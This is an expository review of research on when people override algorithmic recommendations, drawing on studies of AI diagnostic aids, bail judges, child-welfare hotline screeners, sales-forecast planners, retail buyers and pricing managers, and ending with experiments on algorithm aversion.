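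AI advice raised doctors' accuracy in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with the AI (75%) and in 78 of 120 without it (65%). The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Simulated consultations are closer to clinical practice than written cases are, because doctors have to reach the diagnosis through a conversation.

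Less experienced people seem to have more to gain. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked on rheumatology cases. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Amin and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of difference. But the students had different cases and systems from the doctors in ALLIANCE, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to experience.

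The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several formats in radiology. A standard answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though both intervals included zero. A trial that tests one format may therefore be weak evidence about another format of the same model's output.

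### From written cases to a clinic

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an image model from 2019 did beat most of the radiologists. The division of cases with the fewest errors still assigned half of them to people, although going by average scores alone would have assigned them all to the AI.

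*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper, argues that the relevant question for practice is whether doctors supported by AI outperform doctors working alone. That comparison leaves out AI working alone. In the management trial, doctors using GPT-4 did not measurably outperform the model, which was clear only because the researchers had also tested GPT-4 alone.

Even a trial that also tests the AI alone provides little evidence about how it would perform in a clinic if the trial uses written cases, because clinicians have already gathered and selected the facts. A patient arrives with a confused story, several complaints and a list of pills that may be out of date. A doctor decides what to ask, examines the patient, notices that he is short of breath when he undresses, and leaves out most of what she hears. The six diagnostic cases summarized the results of that work. GPT-4's 92% measures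 only its reasoning about those summaries, and Goh and colleagues say it doesn't justify diagnosis without a doctor.

Written cases, like many of the old contests between experts and formulas, also give the doctor no private information, because everything the graders reward is on the page for the model to read. The radiology experiment gave doctors some information that the AI lacked, which improved their readings, whereas the AI's predictions did not.

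Management depends on such facts even more than diagnosis does. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre nodule in the upper lung, found by chance in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be right for someone who is unlikely to come back, a scan for someone who dreads an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. A model that knew these things might choose as well as the doctor, but someone has to learn them from the patient first, and the choice is partly the patient's own.

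The mix of cases also differs from general practice, where many patients have ordinary illnesses. The researchers picked the six diagnostic cases from 105, avoiding simple and extremely rare ones. In general practice, an adviser that always suggests another possibility could lead to many needless tests, and a scoring system that rewards every reasonable suggestion would not measure that harm. An hour with six cases also cannot show whether doctors lose some of their own skill after a year of daily use, which some fear because of studies of colonoscopy.

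The trials suggest one possible division of work, in which the doctor collects and checks the facts and the AI combines them, much as Dawes recommended for formulas. The written-case trials support only the AI's part of this. They don't show how well the AI would do with a history taken by a hurried doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis and asks only the questions that fit it. To find out, researchers would have to follow real patients and compare working arrangements, as they have begun to do in breast screening.

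## Overrides by judges, recruiters and child-welfare screeners

Courts, employers and child-welfare agencies have used algorithmic scores for years while leaving the final decision to a person, so their records contain thousands of real overrides. The people who overrode the scores did this work every day and often had information about a case that the algorithm lacked. This makes the records more realistic than an online experiment, but the overrides are harder to evaluate because the decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was right.

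### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bail judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 (15%) then miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Nine of those 70 missed court or were rearrested. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody can tell what they would have done, which is known as the selective labels problem. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (11%), if all ten would have behaved, to 19 in 80 (24%), if none would have, so it could be better or worse than the judge's.

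A researcher might fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. This takes for granted that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is the point in question. If she jailed a man because he had threatened a witness, his real risk may be higher than his score, and the assumption would make the algorithm look better than it is.

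Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around the problem by using the way a large mid-Atlantic city's bail court assigns cases. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so among people arrested at about the same time, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would also apply to the other judges' defendants.

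No judge releases everybody, but judges differ in how many they release, so the researchers can extend the trend to full release. If judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct among 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%, a straight line predicts 14% at full release. To score an algorithm that would release 80% of defendants, the researchers extend the line for only the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Many judges already release nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far.

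Without the rota, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. When they instead tried the most extreme assumptions about jailed defendants, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges and a risk score

For each defendant, the city's judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Across 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the 62 judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

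A judge might override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To measure only the second kind of disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants as she did. If she released 75%, the rule released the 75% with the lowest algorithmic risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would have the same misconduct rate as this rule.

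On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

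According to the paper, releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The share of all defendants who committed misconduct would have risen, though, from 13.2% to 14.7%, because the judges had released only 83% of defendants. But the same figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among the people the judges released. The margin of error on that 9% is wide, but the estimate gives no sign that the judges were jailing the riskiest people.

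The study shows that most judges, even with the algorithm's advice, did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. It can't show whether the advice helped them, because all the judges had it. The algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm built from the same facts, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

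Judges differed from one another much more than they differed, on average, from the algorithm. When judges were ranked by misconduct rate, the rate at the 90th percentile was 6.6 points higher than at the 10th. Luck explains only part of this difference. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who looked one point worse in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second.

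Judges' experience, sex, race, political party and whether they had a law degree did not predict their performance, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges overrode the algorithm in different cases from the other judges, but no less often.

To find out how the judges chose, Angelova and colleagues used the method from the imitation studies Dawes reviewed. They built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, then worked out how well the predicted decisions would have turned out. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

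Part of this result follows from sorting the judges by performance. The two imitations performed alike, which is more informative because it suggests that the groups differed in how they used private information. Most of the experts in Dawes's review lost accuracy when they departed from their own usual policy, but a minority of these judges seem to have gained from it by finding some of Meehl's broken legs.

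Some of the private information was in the pretrial report, though the algorithm didn't use it. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by court staff as a possible threat, both of which predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to race, while the better ones said they gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

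The weaker judges also reacted to information unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The drop was largest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study.

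Across all the judges, the drop in releases was concentrated among non-white defendants, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate. The release rate was back to normal by the fourth shift, so the judges probably learned nothing lasting about risk. The contrast between the two groups is less certain than the drop itself. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the estimates are independent.

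The better judges were also about 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the weaker ones relied more on cash bail. Angelova and colleagues regard this as another use of private information, because a judge has to know what a defendant needs. But if supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did rather than predicting it better. A court could then copy them by attaching the same conditions to releases the algorithm chose.

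The researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to pick out the best 10% and let only them override the algorithm. Even their "high-skill" group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm, because it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse was below 90%.

### Managers who override a hiring test

Employers also never see how the applicants they rejected would have worked out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who could hire against a job test's recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode the test made worse hires overall. If managers had mostly overridden the test because they knew something important about an applicant, the frequent overriders should have done at least as well as the others.

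The inference relies on comparing managers, so it is fair only if they were choosing from similar applicants. A manager in a town with few good candidates might have to override the test more often and would still end up with weaker staff. The measure of a good hire also has to match what the manager was looking for. If an employer judges hires by how long they stay, a manager who picks ambitious people who soon leave for promotions elsewhere will look like a poor judge of applicants.

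Frequent overriding predicted worse results among these managers but not among the bail judges. An employer or a court therefore can't assume that the person who overrides most often makes the most harmful overrides, and would have to check how the cases turned out.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when an algorithm goes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the workers who answer the county's child-abuse hotline and decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's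 approval to drop it.

For some time the system wrongly read certain records as zero, so the workers saw incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers' decisions had followed those or the scores they were shown.

The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but their choice of reports changed. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

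Child-welfare screeners also seemed to make up for many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports labelled mandatory.

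The extra investigations often led the county to open a case. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

In this study, a "correct" score is the one the model would have produced without the fault. The workers brought decisions closer to what the model would have recommended without the fault, which is different from improving on a working model. They were well placed to do this because they had heard the call and could open the records that the system was misreading, so while the fault lasted they had information that the model effectively lacked.

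The workers need not have noticed any fault. Someone who judged each report mainly from the call and the records, and only partly from the score, would produce much the same pattern. That is still a useful safeguard, but it depends on people who can do the job without the score. These workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

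Selective labels also limit what the study can show. The workers dropped about a third of the reports marked mandatory. Dropped reports are not investigated, so there is no finding to show whether dropping them was right. We know that the workers accepted many reports that had been scored too low, but not how many correct warnings they dismissed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of mistakes people made when calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. People may therefore correct errors mainly in one direction, and that direction seems to vary with the job.

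### A randomised test of advice to a judge

Unlike the earlier studies, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation.

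| Judge and algorithm compared | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the algorithm chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the advice, they agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often, but they did not make significantly fewer errors. The judge made an error if someone released on a signature then missed court or was arrested, or if someone required to post cash bail would have attended court and not been arrested without it.

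Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but researchers can use random assignment to measure how much the advice changed it. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people, of whom 750 would behave if released on a signature. If the judge releases 600 of those 750 without the advice and 610 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 150 cases to 140. If 800 people in each half would behave, it falls from 200 to 190. The difference is ten either way, so the researchers don't need to know how many people would behave.

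The algorithm never decided cases alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it clearly would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, while the number of people wrongly released would not have differed significantly. Following the algorithm would therefore have made decisions harsher without clearly improving safety.

This study and the one by Angelova and colleagues measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they compared only how well judge and algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge.

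For rare outcomes, the difference in strictness alone can determine the result. About 5% of the people in the study were arrested for a new violent crime. If 5% would also be the rate with everyone released on a signature, a rule that requires bail from 36% of defendants must require it unnecessarily from at least 31% of all defendants, however well it ranks them. The judge can't have required bail unnecessarily from more than 25%. The Dane County algorithm might therefore have ranked people better than the judge and still performed worse because of where its designers put the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would be much easier than improving the predictions.

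The researchers also concluded that it was worthwhile for a judge to see or follow the advice only when a person had fairly high scores and a warning about violence. Even then, choosing when to show the advice would have reduced errors in predicting new arrests by only about one percentage point.

They also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same facts about each person and asked it to decide. Llama 3 also would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge. The test used one prompt and a model that is now at least two years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

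Ben-Michael and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in September 2025, still using interim data. In the 2024 version, they said these data covered about 40% of the trial's cases, and they presented the results as an illustration of the method, so the final results could differ.

### Advice that changes the cost of a mistake

A judge can follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations not only informing judges but also changing the consequences they face for certain decisions.

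This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which fear of blame makes a judge stricter than she thinks right. If a lenient recommendation lets her say she followed the official advice, she may release people she would otherwise have jailed, even though her opinion of their risk hasn't changed.

If this is right, counting overrides is a poor way to measure how much people trust an algorithm. Whoever sets the cut-off between "release" and "detain" would also have some control over how lenient judges are, even if judges learn nothing new from the scores. A county could reduce the number of people in jail this way, deliberately or by accident.

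Judges may also use this cover more readily for some defendants than for others. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

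### Whether the measured outcome is the right one

To call an override a mistake, a researcher must know what the person was supposed to achieve. Suppose a judge must jail one of two defendants, whose risks are 20% and 22%. If jailed, the second would lose his job and his children's home. If she jails the first, the method used by Angelova and colleagues counts this as a small error, because it assumes judges release people in order of risk. Someone who thinks she should also consider the harm jail does would call it a good decision.

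The law in the city they studied supports their assumption. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and the court explicitly tells them so. The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges were concentrating on the worst crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the result either, since the more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally.

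None of these checks can separate the effect of policing on arrest records from the effect of defendants' behaviour. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people who live there will have higher arrest rates for the same behaviour. The algorithm's predictions and the researchers' measure of misconduct would both reflect that difference, so a judge who correctly allowed for it would look less accurate than she was.

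In child welfare, it is less safe to assume that a worker who overrides a score disagrees with it. The Allegheny score estimates the chance of future harm or contact with the agency, but a worker also has to consider what the caller said, whether someone has visited the family recently and how many investigators are free. The county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time. A worker who drops a high-scoring report because a colleague visited last week may still agree with the score.

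People who agree on which outcomes matter may still disagree about how much each one matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how the choice between judge and algorithm depends on the harm of unnecessary bail. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the data favour the judge when unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the data favour the judge when unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for such a crime. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and for them the study doesn't settle who should decide. But it found no weighting at which the data clearly favoured the algorithm.

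Other decisions have no single outcome to measure. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once, while the algorithms that advise them often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them. A judge who overrides a low-risk prediction may have misjudged the offender, or she may have accepted the prediction but decided that the crime still deserved prison.

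## Overrides in retail, warehouses and demand forecasting

Changes to a sales forecast are easier to evaluate than bail decisions. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. A sales planner who changes a forecast can compare it with actual sales within weeks, because customers decide what to buy regardless of the forecast. Companies often log the algorithm's forecast, the planner's change and the eventual sales, so a researcher can score both forecasts for every product. However, if a planner cuts a forecast too far and the shelf runs empty, the shop records fewer sales than customers wanted, which makes the cut look better than it was.

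With other business decisions, no one sees what the alternative would have produced. A shop, for example, learns how a coat sells only at the price it charged. But a retailer can ignore managers' overrides in randomly chosen stores and compare profits there with profits in the stores where overrides stand. Few courts would agree to run the same experiment on their judges' decisions.

### Planners who change sales forecasts

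Forecasting software typically extrapolates each product's past sales, and planners then meet colleagues from sales and marketing to revise the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction.

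The companies were a retailer and makers of drugs, food and cleaning products. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) had broken down the results for the three manufacturers. In the table, the error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. A change counts as small if it was below the median for changes in the same direction at that company.

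| Planner's change | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% |

Small upward changes at these companies went the right way only slightly more than half the time, and at the retailer just 36% did. Upward changes lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them led to very large errors. Measuring errors as percentages exaggerates this effect. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of zero is off by 100%, but a forecast of 400 is off by 300%. Part of the apparent advantage of downward changes therefore comes from using percentage errors, though this doesn't affect the counts of changes that went the right or wrong way.

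Fildes and Goodwin (2007) suggest some explanations in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, after watching the companies' review meetings. A planner who makes a large change may have to answer to senior managers if it goes wrong, so she is likely to have a good reason for it. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they had done some work. A consultant told the researchers that people change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting than of those that come up later. The upward errors seemed to come from optimism about promotions, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales.

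If the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining ones would have cut the mean error by about 9 percentage points instead of 3.6, averaged over every forecast that planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin say the cut would have been over 20 points, but this overstates the effect of a ban because their figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered.

A ban on small changes looks even less promising. In a test on later data, Fildes and colleagues discarded the smaller half of the changes, and accuracy did not generally improve, because small changes can't move a forecast far in either direction. Their main drawback may be the time they take. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours.

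It is less clear that the good changes relied on private information. The retailer's software had larger errors than a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales, so a planner could have improved some forecasts without knowing anything the software didn't. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant cues, much like the experts who too often treat a case as an exception to the formula.

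### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's algorithm identified products that stores should stop stocking. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the algorithm used car registrations, weather and sales history, but the company's buyers kept more than half of the products it chose to drop. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

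Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the great majority of the parts were for mature or declining products.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well on new products because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through the dealer, so the manufacturers who supply dealers see demand for a new part before an independent retailer does. The algorithm had no sales history for these parts and no access to the buyers' conversations with suppliers.

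The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, since it randomised stores and not what the buyers knew. Every override by the buyers kept a part that the algorithm had marked for removal. If the algorithm marked new parts for removal too early, the retailer might have gained as much from a rule that no store may drop a part in its first year, with no buyer involved. Testing whether the buyers' knowledge helped would require comparing their choices among new parts with such a rule.

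### Using what people know as an input

People can also contribute what they know before the algorithm decides. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) describe an experiment at a spare parts chain. An algorithm set stock levels, but for some products the merchants could first change the sales forecast it used. Profits on those products were 4.92% higher on average than on products left entirely to the algorithm.

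The web appendix includes a useful test of whether such changes contain enough information to be worth making. Let e be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and u the merchant's change. The new error is e + u, and its variance is

var(e) + var(u) + 2cov(e, u).

The merchant's change adds var(u) to the total whether or not the merchant knows anything. It reduces the total only if cov(e, u) is negative enough to outweigh that, which requires the ratio r = −cov(e, u)/var(u) to be above one-half. For example, raising forecasts by 10 units helps only if the algorithm's forecasts were on average more than five units too low. In this experiment var(u) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so r was 0.87, well above the threshold, and the merchants' changes reduced the total.

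A merchant with an r of 0.3 would make the forecasts worse, even though her changes contained some information. The company could still benefit by applying only 30% of each change, which minimises the variance. The test therefore separates whether people know something useful from whether they should set the final number.

The merchants' knowledge was most valuable on a small share of the range. The top tenth of products by the previous year's earnings accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in profit, and the next tenth for most of the rest. In three of the four lowest-earning tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profits slightly. Based on the figures in the appendix, letting merchants review only the top three-tenths would have produced a gain about 7% larger than letting them review everything. Merchants may take more care with high-earning products, but there is also more money to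 gain on them, since the top tenth generated 62% of the range's gross margin.

Neither the car-part nor the spare-part experiment directly compared changing an algorithm's inputs with overriding its decisions, so the two don't establish that people should do only the first. They also involved different decisions, since buyers in the earlier experiment vetoed removals, while merchants in the later one could move a forecast up or down.

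How a company asks for the information also matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people how much the forecast should change because of facts the algorithm lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. For example, a planner might have private facts that shift sales by amounts with a standard deviation of 20 units. If she forecasts from scratch, she also misreads the sales history by random amounts with the same standard deviation. A model given only her forecast can't separate the two, so it should move the algorithm's forecast halfway toward hers, which leaves an error of about 14 units from the private facts. If she reports only the effect of those facts, and does so correctly, the model can remove that error. The advantage disappears for someone who reads the sales history without random error.

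A company with years of planners' changes can use them to estimate how much weight to give new ones. To estimate this weight, Fildes and colleagues' 2006 study fitted a model to about 80% of each company's data, separately for upward and downward changes, and tested it on the later forecasts. The table shows the mean errors from that test.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Software alone | With the planner's full change | With the change reweighted |
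|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Reweighting removed most of the harm from upward changes and kept the benefit of downward ones. The manufacturers' planners had already judged the downward changes about right, so the model could do little to improve them. A cruder rule of applying half of every change reduced the manufacturers' mean error on upward changes to 38.1% but raised it on downward ones to 49.3%, so using a single rule for all changes discards useful information about their direction.

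*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a more elaborate method, in which the algorithm repeatedly reweights human judgments and its own predictions as it trains. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast, averaging the two forecasts, or feeding the judgments into the model as an ordinary input.

All these methods depend on people continuing to report honestly. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put in less effort if a formula corrects them, or exaggerate their changes to cancel the correction. A company may also want planners to see their changes take effect, because people accept a forecast more readily when they can adjust it.

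### Packers who choose a different box

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a case where overrides became data for the algorithm. In warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. It is designed to fill the boxes as fully as possible. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and these packages took longer to pack.

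Sun and colleagues distinguish departures based on better information from those caused by complexity. A worker holding the items may see a better way to pack them than the algorithm found. Or the prescribed arrangement may be possible but too fiddly for the worker to manage or want to try. In either case, the worker may lose time on the prescribed box before fetching a larger one.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

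Alibaba did not have to decide whether each worker was right, because a box that is too small in practice slows packing whether the reason is a bulky item or an impatient packer. But an algorithm trained to anticipate overrides will also adapt to bad habits. A worker who always reaches for a bigger box would lead it to prescribe bigger boxes, which waste cardboard and space in the van. Packing time alone can't show whether the time saved is worth that waste.

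### Managers who set prices

Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to recommended price cuts for clearance sales, mainly to learn why managers depart from recommendations. The study covered seven sales campaigns, according to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). The researchers see distrust of the system as a major reason managers stick to old practice.

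Small changes to the screen had some effect. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the system had to emphasise the goal of higher revenue as well as present the old measures in a new way. Managers for countries where Zara owned its stores had begun to consider the new measure before it appeared on the screen, and they then followed the recommendations slightly more often. Following more recommendations does not necessarily mean earning more, so these results are better evidence of how to change managers' behaviour than of whether their overrides were mistakes.

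At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms set most prices, and managers can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, reports two experiments there that covered more than 700,000 products. In one, the company used a forecast of profit margins to identify products on which managers' prices would probably do badly, and blocked overrides on those products. Profits rose significantly.

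This shows that a company can predict some harmful overrides before they take effect. It doesn't show that the average override lost money, because the company blocked only the ones it expected to fail. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues could not identify the best judges reliably enough to give only them the power to override. Sorting overrides by product may be easier than sorting people, since a large retailer has far more products than a court has judges.

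### What managers are trying to achieve

The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had by far the worst record in their data. Its planners' upward changes to the software's forecasts raised the mean error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those changes were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough for all but the busiest weeks, rather than the most likely sales. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550. These numbers may have been sensible stock levels even though they were bad forecasts, but nobody could tell because the company had never compared the cost of empty shelves with the cost of extra stock.

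The opposite can happen too, when a manager's private interest differs from the company's. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding the model when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides did harm when the managers were responding to pressure from others in the business or to badly designed incentives. The same manager, with the same skill, could therefore help with one product and do harm with another.

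An order log often doesn't show which of these explanations is right. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended one and rushing to order when it didn't. The researchers regard this as a sign of behavioural bias. But a manager might have good reason to postpone an order if the stockroom is full, or to order early if tomorrow's delivery lorry is half empty. To tell bias from good judgement, a company would have to record the reason for each override at the time. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they did this for forecasts, but none of the four companies the pair observed did it effectively.

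Most of the experiments were also each run at a single company, and their results may depend on the trade. The car-parts retailer turned over its stock only about once a year, and a customer with a broken car will not wait for a back order. A supermarket sells thousands of cartons of milk a week, so within days of a new brand's launch its algorithm would have enough sales to learn from, and a buyer's tip from a supplier would soon lose its value.

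## Why people reject good advice and accept bad advice

Bail judges, radiologists and sales planners often changed an algorithm's output, or gave it too little weight, when they would have done better to follow it. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, which means giving an algorithm's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a doctor might accept a chatbot's wrong diagnosis when she could have corrected it.

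### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people abandon an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

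One group practised on 15 applicants and, after each, saw their own prediction, the model's and the true rank. A second group saw only the model's results, a third saw only their own, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true rank.

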